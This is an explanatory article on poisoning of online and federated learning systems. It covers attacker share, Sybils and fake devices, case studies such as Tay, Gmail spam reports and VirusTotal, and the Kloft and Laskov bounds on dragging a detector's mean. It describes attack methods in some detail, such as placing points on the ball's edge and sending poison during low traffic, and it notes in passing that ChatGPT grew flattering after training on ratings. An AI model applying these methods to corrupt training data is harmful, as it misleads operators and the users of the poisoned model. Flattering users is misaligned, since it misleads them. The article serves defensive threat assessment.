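# Poisoning of continuously updated models by a few fake devices or accounts

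## Systems that keep learning from devices and accounts

Online learning is machine learning that continues while people use the model. The operator releases a model, collects new data from the devices and accounts that use it, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and releases it again, perhaps daily or every few months. Search engines, recommender systems, malware detectors and social media chatbots can work this way. This keeps the model current, but it also gives anyone who can open an account or run a device some influence over what the model learns. Poisoning is the deliberate misuse of that influence.

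In offline training, the older arrangement, the operator collects a dataset, closes it and trains once. An attacker has to get bad material in before the dataset closes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to do this, which is to plant the material on web pages and wait for automated collectors to pick it up. After the dataset closes, the attacker can do nothing more until somebody trains again. With online learning, the attacker can submit bad material, look at the next model and improve the next submission. But honest contributions also keep arriving, and if only recent data counts, old poison eventually drops out.

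### One update cycle

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) examines a small security system that looks for unusual program launches. Programs often start other programs, as when a browser opens a PDF reader or an installer opens a helper. But Microsoft Word rarely starts the Windows command prompt, and when it does, that is a strong sign that somebody has opened a malicious attachment. To tell ordinary launches from suspicious ones, the system learns from the computers it protects which programs normally start which others.

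Each of 247 computers counted its own launches for 24 hours and sent the table of counts to a server. The server added up the tables and used the totals to calculate how unusual each pair was. It then sent the new model back to all the computers, which used it to evaluate the next launches and kept counting.

A server can check what it receives before combining it. In this setup, it did little more than add up the raw numbers. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter system, which Google uses for training on Android phones. It uses an Android feature called remote attestation to test whether the device and the app are genuine.

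In the last step of the cycle, the new model influences the next submissions, and the strength of this influence varies a lot. Detectors have little influence, because computers mostly launch the same programs however the detector classifies them. Models that make suggestions or rankings have much more. Bonawitz and colleagues describe an app that stores each suggestion it showed and whether the user accepted it, and these records become training data. Users can't accept an item that the model never shows, so a shift in one cycle may affect the next.

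Phone keyboards have a fast cycle of training rounds within a slower cycle of releases. The next-word model that Bonawitz and colleagues report on went through 3,000 rounds of training in five days, at two or three minutes a round. Users saw no predictions from models still in training, and engineers compared the finished model with the old one in live tests before release. The model could therefore influence what people typed, and so its later training data, only after release. An attacker gets feedback sooner, because the server sends the current model to every device it picks for a round, including dishonest ones.

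### What contributors send

The launch counts are raw data, meaning records of events that the server can read. Anyone with access to the server could open a computer's table and see which programs had started which. The average computer reported 91,007 launches in a day. Kirichenko and colleagues call each table a "local model", which is fair for a model made of counts, but the table is still a tally of events.

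Model updates are much harder to read. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses them for features such as next-word prediction and automatic correction. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as training on typing while the text itself stays on the phone. The phone downloads the current model and trains it a little further on what its owner has typed, but only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. It then sends back the changes to the parameters and keeps the text. Apple has also used this method, called federated learning, for its QuickType keyboard, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021).

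*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training Gboard models with between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. An update to one of these models is a list of about that many small numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it what its sender typed, or whether the sender typed anything. For two of the models, the server could not see individual lists because a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation revealed only their sum.

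The third kind of contribution is a rating. A user asks a chatbot a question, reads the answer and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. If the operator trains on these votes, it stores the question, the answer and the vote, and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. A vote carries far less information than an update with millions of numbers, and the voter cannot set the model's parameters directly, but the voter chooses which answers to judge and normally writes the question too. Product ratings in online shops are an older example. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks in which fake users rate products so that the system recommends a chosen item to real customers.

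### The federated averaging formula

A server that receives a few thousand updates has to turn them into one. The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. It is a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} p_k}$$

- $t$ is the number of the round.
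- $w_t$ is the list of the shared model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list after it.
- $S_t$ is the set of contributors whose updates the server combines in that round.
- $k$ stands for one contributor in that set.
- $\Delta_k$ is contributor $k$'s update: its parameters after local training minus the parameters it received.
- $p_k$ is the weight the server gives to contributor $k$.
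- $\sum_{k \in S_t}$ means "add up over all contributors in the round".

Wang and colleagues give this form. The original uses $n_k/n$ as the weights, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on device $k$ and $n$ is the total over all devices. It sums over every device, although only a random sample reports in a given round. Read literally, the original would therefore give weights that add up to less than one in a round. Dividing by the total weight of the devices that reported corrects this.

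Suppose three phones have 10, 30 and 60 training examples, and their updates to a single parameter are +1, +1 and −1. If the server weights each phone by its number of examples, the parameter moves by (10 + 30 − 60) / 100, which is −0.2. If every phone counts equally, it moves by (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. The direction changes only because the weights $p_k$ are different.

McMahan and colleagues weighted each device's update by its amount of data, which they expected to vary because some people use an app far more than others. The 2023 Gboard models average the devices equally, regardless of how much typing produced each update. In the 2019 pseudo-code from Bonawitz and colleagues, the phone computes its weight from its local data and sends it with the update. An attacker's phone could presumably report any weight, unless another part of the system checked it.

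The formula doesn't limit the size of $\Delta_k$ either, so a contributor with a small weight can still move the model far by sending a large update.

### Poisoning, targeted and untargeted

Poisoning means submitting contributions chosen to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the records and lets the normal training software process them. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) treats model poisoning as strictly stronger than data poisoning. An attacker who writes updates directly can send any update that false records could produce.

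Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on chosen inputs and leaves its behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged. For the launch detector, that could mean making "Word starts the command prompt" look routine while every other pair scores about the same as before. Goldblum and colleagues mention a speech recognition case in which the target is one particular person saying one digit. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general, as when a keyboard's suggestions get worse for everybody.

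Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, consider untargeted attacks harder to carry out because the attacker has to shift the output on many inputs at once. Operators are also more likely to notice them, since ordinary testing reveals a fall in overall accuracy but usually misses a change to one input in a million. The line between targeted and untargeted attacks isn't sharp. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, point out that an attack can look like general disruption and still affect mainly one class of data.

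### Sybils, fake devices and hijacked ones

A Sybil is one of several fake identities run by a single attacker. Running Sybils can multiply the effect of poisoning, though it is not itself poisoning, as Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note. The size of the increase depends on how the system weights each identity. If every identity counts equally, ten identities carry ten times the weight of one. If weight is proportional to the number of records, spreading the same 1,000 records over ten accounts adds no total weight, although it makes each account less conspicuous.

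A fake device is software that imitates hardware. Free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on a single computer, and Cao and Gong write that the attacker has complete control over each of them. No real user types or browses on a fake device, so it may have no information about the system beyond the models that the server sends it.

A fake account is a registration with no sincere user behind it, such as a spam account on a social network. It doesn't need a fake device, because a script can run it without a phone and a person can run it from a real one. Whether fake accounts or fake devices matter more to an operator depends on what the server counts. If each account gets one vote, the number of phones used doesn't affect the result.

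A compromised device, unlike a fake one, is a genuine device that an attacker has taken over through malware, a software flaw or a trick played on the owner. It has a real owner, real data and often a long record of honest contributions. Mozaffari and colleagues found that some research on poisoning assumes fake contributors while other research assumes compromised ones, with very different estimates of how many an attacker could control. The two categories overlap a little even in their own paper, which lists botnets (networks of hijacked machines for hire) as a source of fake contributors in one place and of both kinds in another.

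Bonawitz and colleagues also mention content farms that use uncompromised phones to steer a model. Because the phones and their software are real, every one of them would pass a test of whether the device is genuine. Their 2019 design left this problem open.

### The attacker's share

Because the formula uses weights, counting bad accounts can give a badly wrong estimate of an attacker's influence. A better measure is the attacker's share $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu), the fraction of training weight that the attacker supplies.

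$$\nu = \frac{\text{weight of the attacker's contributions}}{\text{weight of all contributions}}$$

Suppose a server pools the records sent by 100 accounts. Ninety-nine of them send 100 records each, and the last sends 3,300, which is a quarter of the 13,200 total. If an attacker controls that last account, the attacker holds 1% of the accounts, but $\nu$ is 25%. If the server gave every account the same weight, $\nu$ would be 1%.

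Even without an attacker, one of the launch detector's 247 computers accounted for 5,610,402 of the 22,478,835 launches reported in a single day, so 0.4% of the contributors had 25% of the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues regard such differences as normal, because a machine that compiles software may start thousands of short-lived programs. An attacker who took over that computer would have gained the same share of the weight.

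A device's share of the training weight also depends on the period over which it is measured. The Gboard training runs combined at least 6,500 devices in each round, and Xu and colleagues estimate the population behind the Spanish model for Spain at 4.21 million. A device supplies up to 1/6,500 of the weight in a round of that size if it takes part, and nothing if it doesn't. With equal turns, each device would take part about once in 647 rounds, but turns are unequal because only phones that are idle and charging can join. An emulated phone can presumably report that it is both at any hour.

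An attacker who wants to change one behavior needs to influence only the part of the model that governs it, and their share of the data there can be much larger than their share of the total. For example, if a chatbot collects two million votes a month and 30 of them concern answers about one small company, adding ten false votes on those answers would have a negligible effect on the total count but would make up 25% of the votes about the company.

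The launch detector's table had 41,975 distinct pairs of programs, some of which were recorded only once across the whole network. The computer that reported such a launch supplied that pair's entire count with one part in 22 million of the model's data. This did not give it control of the pair's score, which also depends on how often each program appears in other pairs.

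## Deciding which attackers to plan for

An operator can't estimate an attacker's share without knowing where the attacker could get in, so the first step of an assessment is to list every route by which data from outsiders can reach training. Buttons and upload forms are obvious, but operators tend to miss routes that nobody designed for contributions, such as a log of which emails people open or a set of labels from another company.

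For each route, the operator records:

- who can submit (anyone on the internet, anyone with an account, or only owners of certain hardware)
- how often one identity can submit, and whether anything enforces the limit
- how much weight a submission carries in training
- how soon it takes effect, which is also how soon the attacker finds out whether it worked
- what an attacker would gain

The last item can be hard to work out because attackers don't always want to promote their own material. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that Google's anti-abuse teams saw some people abuse feedback systems to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Others bought fake likes for innocent people's content, either to hide their own tracks or to get those people punished, so the person who seems to benefit from an attack may have had nothing to do with it.

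### The list for an invented spam filter

Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every night on the last 30 days of data. The provider gives each press of the "spam" or "not spam" button a weight of 1 and sets the other weights relative to that.

| Route into training | Who can submit, and how often | Weight | Takes effect | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not spam" button | Any account holder, 50 times a day | 1 | Next morning | Their own spam reaches inboxes |
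| "Spam" button | Any account holder, 50 times a day | 1 | Next morning | A competitor's newsletter goes to the junk folder |
| Opening or replying to an email, which counts as a sign that it was wanted | Any account holder, no limit | 0.1 | Next morning | Their own spam reaches inboxes |
| Trap addresses, which have no owner and should receive only spam | Anyone who can send email, no limit | 1 | Next morning | A competitor's newsletter goes to the junk folder |
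| Labels from a security company | Anyone who can mislead that company | 5 | Within a week | Either of the above |
| Successful appeals by blocked senders | Any sender, once a week per domain | 50 | Within two days | Their own spam reaches inboxes |

Now suppose a spammer sells knee cream. In 30 days, honest users press the buttons three million times, but only 300 of those presses concern emails about knee cream. The spammer opens 20 accounts, sends knee cream emails to all of them instead of waiting for suitable emails to arrive, and presses "not spam" 15 times in each. Those 300 presses are 0.01% of the total but half of what the filter learns from the buttons about knee cream.

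The daily limit doesn't help much. Over the whole window, 20 accounts making 50 presses a day each could add up to 30,000 presses, or 99% of those about knee cream. A slow attack may also be harder to notice than a sudden one. In 2020, *How AI is already being poisoned against you*, from the Finnish security company F-Secure, described attackers who use throwaway accounts to find out what a system detects, then feed in bad data gradually so that no single day stands out. Some of F-Secure's researchers built and attacked the launch detector.

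Staff read every appeal, but a spammer who wins three gains as much weight as 150 button presses. Against the same 300 honest presses, that is a third of the total weight, and it requires no email account. The trap addresses don't require an account either, so stricter account checks wouldn't protect them.

The security company's labels are the attacker's least direct route. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show how an attacker could corrupt such labels by hiding small malicious patterns in harmless programs, which makes antivirus products label the programs as malware. A detector trained on those labels then learns the errors, even though the attacker has sent nothing to the detector's operator.

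### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay is probably the best-known example of poisoning, but it is a less clear example than its reputation suggests.

The submissions were ordinary tweets. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes them to users of the message board 4chan but doesn't estimate how many took part. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

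Some of Tay's output required no learning, because its "repeat after me" command made it post whatever text a user gave it. That command was a design flaw rather than poisoning. But according to MITRE, Tay also trained on its conversations and later used offensive language with people who had done nothing to prompt it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also reported that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts itself.

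Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that "many believed" Tay had learned the phrases it repeated. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* noted that Tay's website promised the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. That suggests some kind of learning from users, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft updated the model's parameters during those 24 hours. Tay could have stored phrases and looked them up later. Poisoning seems the likelier explanation for the unprompted posts, though these accounts don't prove it.

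Microsoft first said it was making "adjustments". It then apologised and, as BBC's *Tay* reported, withdrew the bot from Twitter for the foreseeable future.

### Gmail's spam filter

The less famous Gmail case is better evidence that criminals deliberately target training data. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts.

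This was an attempt to poison a learned model, which is only a guess in Tay's case. Bursztein, who saw the attack from Google's side, says the attackers aimed to shift the boundary that the classifier had learned between good and bad email. The attack also matches the first row of the invented filter's list almost exactly.

Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts the spammers used, what Google did about those four attempts, whether it retrained on any of the false reports, or whether more spam got through as a result. His general advice is to make sure that a small group of users or IP addresses can't supply a large fraction of the training data, which limits the attacker's share. The case shows that an operator should expect such attempts, but it can't be used to estimate how many accounts a successful one would take.

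### VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus products scan it. Security companies also use the uploaded files and the scan results to improve their own detectors, so a single upload can reach the training data of several companies.

MITRE dates this case to 2020 and lists the attacker as unknown. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks up files and demands payment). Somebody had uploaded many samples to the site within a short time. The samples were all compiled at the same moment, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used a tool called metame to rewrite one real piece of ransomware into many variants. Most of the variants wouldn't run, yet several antivirus companies began to classify them as that ransomware.

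MITRE treats this as poisoning of the dataset that the companies' models learn from. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Existing detection rules could have recognised leftover pieces of the original ransomware without any company retraining a model, and calling a broken copy of ransomware "ransomware" is not obviously a mistake. MITRE doesn't say how many accounts were involved, report a measured change in any detector, or include a response from VirusTotal or the antivirus companies. It also lists no references that would let a reader check the claim.

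The case does show how easily someone can turn one real sample into many. An operator who counts files without checking how similar they are may give a single uploader far more weight than intended.

### False traffic on Waze and Google Maps

In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel wrote software that imitated phones running the navigation app Waze. The simulated phones reported false positions, and Waze showed a traffic jam that didn't exist. In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart containing 99 real phones through the streets, and Google Maps showed heavy traffic on nearly empty roads. Google responded that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but couldn't yet identify handcarts.

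Neither stunt is a clear case of poisoning, though both appear in discussions of it. A live traffic map estimates current speeds from the phones on the road, so the jam disappears when the phones leave. The false data changed what the service displayed, but there is no sign that it changed a model's parameters.

A practical test is to delete the false submissions and see whether the behaviour returns to normal without retraining. If it does, the attacker only fed false live data to the service. By that test, another of Bursztein's examples is probably not poisoning either. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on the CNN app to push down its ranking in the app stores. If a store calculates its ranking directly from the ratings, removing the false ones restores the ranking.

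The same submission can do both kinds of damage. If a map company stores today's positions and later trains a model on them to predict next Monday's traffic, the positions reported from the handcart enter the training data too. An operator listing routes of attack should therefore consider later uses of each submission as well as the first.

Weckert's 99 phones were genuine, so like the phones in a content farm they would have passed a hardware check.

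### How often such attacks happen

F-Secure has published two apparently contradictory answers to the question of how common poisoning attacks are. In its 2020 article, the company said that they were already "an industry", and pointed to cheap services that sell app ratings, restaurant reviews and social media engagement. About nine months later, Patel (2021) wrote in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* that practical attacks on real machine-learning systems remained, "to our knowledge", close to non-existent.

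The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an attack. People who include every fake review or follower that a recommender might learn from will find many attacks, while those who want proof that an attacker changed a trained model will find very few. Patel's article concerns detectors that learn from many computers, and his colleagues had no real poisoned submissions to study, only ones they had made themselves. His statement was reasonable for that kind of system but too strong for machine learning as a whole, since Bursztein had described the attempts on Gmail three years earlier.

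MITRE now marks training-data poisoning as "Realized", which means that somebody has used the technique in a real incident. This is the highest of three grades in the maturity filter, which Cunningham (2026) lists among the recent additions to ATLAS. The grade doesn't show how often poisoning happens, and the incidents that MITRE links to it include Tay and VirusTotal, which are both old and open to doubt.

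Newer claims of poisoning attacks also need checking. In 2025, Trend Micro described one ATLAS case as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies it as an exercise in which Trend Micro's researchers found AI models in storage that outsiders could overwrite. The case involved no contributor accounts. Models can also learn harmful behavior from users without an attack. For example, ChatGPT became excessively flattering in 2025 after an update that drew partly on users' ratings.

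None of the cases above shows an outsider sending forged updates to a federated model in real use, so the narrow version of the 2021 statement has not been clearly refuted. The broad version is wrong, at least for spam filters, where attempts were routine by 2018. How often these attempts succeed is unknown.

The small number of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, mainly because a successful attack may go unnoticed. F-Secure gives the example of an online shop that starts recommending product B beside product A. Shoppers who notice find it odd and move on. Kirichenko and colleagues simulated attacks on the launch detector and found that some of the changes could be mistaken for concept drift, which is ordinary change in the data over time.

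An operator who suspects poisoning has to work out which accounts were fake, and may never be sure. Even an operator who confirms an attack may not report it publicly. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) offers a form for reporting AI incidents, but a company that fills it in admits a weakness and may help the next attacker. Google published its experience but left out the numbers that other operators would most want.

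Poisoning may also be truly uncommon in some places, because attackers often have easier options. A spammer can keep rewording an email until it gets through, and Bursztein describes one who tried to get past Gmail by adding an invisible attachment full of reputable web addresses. If a trick like that works, it works at once, without any retraining. Poisoning becomes more attractive when the attacker needs the same trick to keep working, or wants to harm somebody else's content.

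The number of published incidents is therefore a poor guide to which attackers an operator should plan for. Access, weight and gain are better guides. For the invented filter, the spammer with a few dozen accounts comes first, because Google has seen groups try the same thing and the reward is immediate. A competitor who signs up the trap addresses for somebody's newsletter comes second, because that attack is free and needs no account, although no case above matches it. Misleading the security company takes more work for a slower result, so an attacker who tries it can come third, unless the provider gives the company's labels more weight.

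## Calculating how far a few contributors can move the model

After listing the ways into training and who could use them, an operator still needs to work out how much an attack could change the model. For a running mean, which is a simple kind of model, this takes a few lines of algebra. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does the calculation for a detector that looks for unusual web requests. Most models in use are more complicated, but the attacker's share of the data, the length of the window and the pull of honest data matter in them too.

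### The detector and the attack

The detector turns each request into a point, which is a list of numbers such as the frequency of each three-byte sequence in the request. It keeps the mean of past points, $c$, and raises an alarm if a new point lies further than a fixed distance $r$ from $c$. Otherwise, it accepts the point and uses it to update the mean. The region of accepted points is therefore a ball of radius $r$ centered at $c$, which moves whenever the mean does.

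The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request whose point lies outside the ball. They can't edit stored data or change $r$, but they can send harmless requests that drag the ball towards that point until the ball contains it. The detector discards any request outside the ball, so the best place for each harmless one is on the edge, in the direction of the malicious point. Each update moves the edge a little, and the attacker places the next request on the new edge.

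Progress is measured in radii:

$$D = \frac{\text{distance the mean has moved towards the malicious point}}{r}$$

If the malicious point starts three radii from the mean, the attacker needs $D = 2$, because the mean has to come within one radius of that point. The number of attack points is $i$, and $n$ is the number of points in the initial sample or, for a detector that discards old points, in the window.

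### Full memory and a fixed window

Suppose for now that the attacker supplies every new point. If the detector remembers everything, attack point number $k$ is one of $n + k$ points in the new mean. It lies $r$ beyond the old mean, so it moves the mean by $r/(n+k)$. Adding up these steps gives

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. Each new point counts for less than the one before, so the attack slows down. To reach a given distance $D$, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points, which grows exponentially with $D$.

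The drawback of full memory is that honest changes count for less and less too. A detector that has to keep up with them needs a window. In the simplest version, the update is $c' = c + (x - c)/n$, where $x$ is the new point and $n$ stays constant. Every attack point then moves the mean by $r/n$, however many came before it, and

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

For $n = 10{,}000$, the two formulas give:

| Shift $D$ | Attack points needed with full memory | Attack points needed with a fixed window |
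|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 510 | 500 |
| 0.18 | 1,970 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 17,200 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 63,900 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 1,474,000 | 50,000 |

Full memory makes it very hard to move the model far but does little to prevent small shifts. The real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested needed shifts of only about 0.06 to 0.18.

The formula for the fixed window also depends on which point the detector deletes when it adds a new one. It holds exactly if each new point replaces an average one, and on average if the detector deletes a stored point at random. Kloft and Laskov argue, without a separate proof, that the result is essentially the same for a detector that deletes its oldest point, as a filter trained on the last 30 days does. The growth is still linear in that case, but it is faster because the oldest points lie furthest back in the direction of the attack, so deleting them helps the attacker.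 In the long run each attack point moves the mean by $2r/(n+1)$, almost twice as far as the formula gives. With a window of 10,000 points, the attacker reaches $D = 2$ after about 11,600 attack points instead of 20,000.

Deleting the stored point nearest to the new one keeps the rest of the sample varied, but in high dimensions (many numbers per point) it was even less secure than replacing an average point. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. The mean still moved linearly, and it moved faster as the number of dimensions rose.

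### An attacker with a limited share

Attackers with a few accounts don't supply every point. Suppose each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from an honest contributor otherwise. An attack point moves the mean forward by $r/n$. Honest points scatter around the original mean, which is now $D$ radii behind, so on average an honest point pulls the mean back by $Dr/n$. The expected change in $D$ for each arriving point is therefore

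$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}$$

At the start $D$ is zero and nothing pulls back. The pull grows as the mean moves, until it cancels the push. That happens when $(1-\nu)D = \nu$, so the expected shift can never exceed

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with a 5% share of arrivals can't push the expected shift past about 0.053, however long the attack lasts. With a window of 10,000, the shift reaches half that limit after about 7,300 arrivals, about 365 of them the attacker's, and 90% of it after about 24,200.

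Increasing the window length $n$ slows the attack but doesn't change the limit on how far it can move the model. With full memory, the push and the pull still balance at the same place, but the attacker needs about 103,000 arrivals to get 90% of the way there.

This limit implies that attackers must supply at least $D/(1+D)$ of the data the detector receives to achieve a shift of $D$. For $D = 2$, that is two thirds of the data.

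These are averages, and a single run will vary around them. For a 5% share and a window of 10,000, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.0075, most of which comes from the ordinary scatter of honest points.

The share in the formula is the attacker's share of the data that goes into the mean under attack. In the invented spam filter, the knee cream spammer supplied half of the button presses about knee cream but only 0.01% of all presses. The limit would be 0.0001 if the provider kept one running mean for all email, but 1 for knee cream if it kept a separate mean for each product. Splitting a model into smaller parts may make it more accurate, but it also gives small attackers a larger share of some parts.

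An attacker can also shift the mean further by sending points when honest traffic is low. Suppose a detector with a window of 10,000 receives 20,000 points a day, and the attacker sends 1,000 of them, or 5%. If the attacker spreads these evenly, the mean can shift by at most 0.053. If the attacker sends them all at night, when only 1,000 honest points arrive, they make up half of the night's 2,000 arrivals and move the mean by about 0.095 before morning. A daily or monthly cap on an attacker's share may therefore allow a larger shift than the formula gives.

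### When honest points stop counting

The limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ rests on several assumptions:

- Honest points are independent of each other and come from one distribution that never changes, with its mean at the detector's starting point.
- Every honest point lies within $r$ of that starting point.
- The attacker knows the method and the current mean exactly. Kloft and Laskov defend this on the grounds that anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the mean.
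- The detector accepts every honest point, even after the ball has moved.

The last of these is unrealistic, and Kloft and Laskov themselves call it "rather artificial". As the ball moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags and discards them, so they no longer pull on the mean. If an attacker sends 5% of the points and the detector discards half of the honest ones, the attacker's share of the points the detector learns from rises to 9.5%. Beyond $D = 2$, the ball contains no honest points, so the attacker's share is 100%.

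Kloft and Laskov drop this assumption and add a safeguard. The operator watches the false alarm rate, meaning the fraction of honest points that the detector flags. If it rises above a fixed limit $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe copy of the model and switches learning off for a while. The expected shift then stays below

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

The proof also requires honest points to scatter symmetrically around their mean. If an attacker supplies 5% of the points, a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 0.5% raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.058, and an $\alpha$ of 2.5% raises it to 0.080. So the simpler formula is nearly right if the operator keeps false alarms rare.

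To use this safeguard, the operator has to measure the false alarm rate accurately, using data that contains no poisoned points. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it, so that there is enough to estimate the rate well. An attacker who only wants the detector to fall out of date could probably misuse the safeguard by trying to set off false alarms until the operator stops the updates.

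### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of exploit generated with Metasploit, a security-testing tool. In their first test, the attacker supplied every new point. The detector stored 250 points and replaced the nearest one each time a new point arrived. The attacks succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the stored points, and a few exploits needed no poisoning.

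They then calculated the share that each type of exploit would need against a detector trained on 1,000 requests, and the results ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. The formula's result of 15.2% for an exploit against Microsoft's IIS web server agrees closely with simulation, where the attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%, but this is only one exploit.

Whether such shares are reassuring depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov point out that supplying 5% or more of the traffic to a busy website would cost a lot. A single computer might supply that share on a quiet site, or for a rarely used part of a model.

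### The same share in offline training

Now suppose the operator collects the same data in advance, discards everything further than $r$ from a clean reference mean, and trains once. The attacker places all their points on the edge of that ball. They make up a fraction $\nu$ of the data and each lies one radius from the centre, so the mean shifts by

$$D = \nu$$

| Attacker's share | Shift in offline training | Largest expected shift in online learning |
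|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 2 |

The offline and online limits are almost equal when the attacker's share is small. At large shares the online limit is higher because the online detector measures distance from a mean that the attacker has already moved, so later attack points can lie further out than the offline filter would have allowed. An online detector that measured distance from a fixed reference would have the offline limit, but it would also discard honest data that had drifted away from the reference.

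For an attacker with a few accounts, this formula therefore doesn't include the main differences from offline poisoning. The bound already covers an attacker who adjusts to each new model, because it assumes that the attacker always knows the current mean.

Concept drift can hide an attack. If honest data moves by $\mu$ radii in the same direction as the attack, the attacker's push and the honest data's pull balance when the mean has moved by $\mu + \nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. An operator who watches only the mean sees this total, and can't tell a 5% attack from an ordinary change in behaviour unless they can predict honest drift to within about 0.05 radii.

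Continuous updating also leaves less time to review the data. A team that trains a model only once can spend weeks examining the dataset first. If a detector with a window of 10,000 points receives 10,000 points a day, an attacker who supplies 5% of them gets halfway to the limit in under 18 hours.

### How poison fades

The running mean also shows how quickly old poison fades once the attacker stops. In the version of the fixed window where each point replaces an average one, every honest point multiplies the expected shift by $1 - 1/n$. After $m$ honest points the shift has fallen to

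$$D_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m$$

where $D_0$ is the shift when the attack ended. It has halved when $m = \ln 2 / \left(-\ln(1 - 1/n)\right)$, which is about $0.69n$. With $n = 10{,}000$, half of the poison's effect is gone after some 6,900 honest points and 90% after about 23,000. A detector that deletes its oldest point forgets completely, because after $n$ honest points no poison is left in the window.

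A detector with full memory recovers much more slowly, because the long memory that slows an attack also slows its reversal. Suppose an attacker has shifted the mean by 0.5, which takes about 6,500 points if the detector started with 10,000. The sample now holds 16,500 points. Halving the shift takes another 16,500 honest points, and removing 90% of it takes about 148,000.

The poison fades only if the detector accepts honest points. If the attacker has pushed the mean more than two radii from where it started, every honest point lies outside the ball and the detector discards them all. The poison then stays until the operator notices and restores an older model.

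An attacker who wants to hold the mean in its shifted position must keep supplying a share $D/(1+D)$ of all new points. A shop that wants its product recommended all year has to do this, but someone breaking into a server needs the detector to accept the malicious request only once, and it makes no difference to them if the detector recovers the next day.

### Classifiers trained one example at a time

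Many classifiers learn online by gradient descent. After each example, the system changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of parameters after $t$ examples, $g_t$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size. The running mean is the special case where the error is half the squared distance between the mean and the new point. A constant learning rate of $1/n$ then gives the fixed window, and a rate that falls as the sample grows gives full memory.

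*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies attacks on this method for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. The paper distinguishes two goals. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. A fully online attacker wants errors throughout training, because people use the model while it learns. Most systems in this field fit the second case, although a phone keyboard that trains for days before each release is closer to the first.

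In the experiments, each classifier learned from a stream of 400 examples. The tasks included telling handwritten 1s from 7s and spam from other email. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could alter a limited number of examples. The attacker's program calculated how a small change to each example would affect the later models, then altered the examples where a change would do the most damage.

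Except on a simple artificial dataset, these attacks did more harm than simply flipping labels or using an attack designed for offline training, which ignored the order of the data. The best points in the stream to poison depended on the learning rate. With a constant or slowly falling rate, a semi-online attacker did best by poisoning the end of the stream, since little training remained to undo the damage. With a rapidly falling rate, the attack concentrated on the start, and the attacks worked best in this setting.

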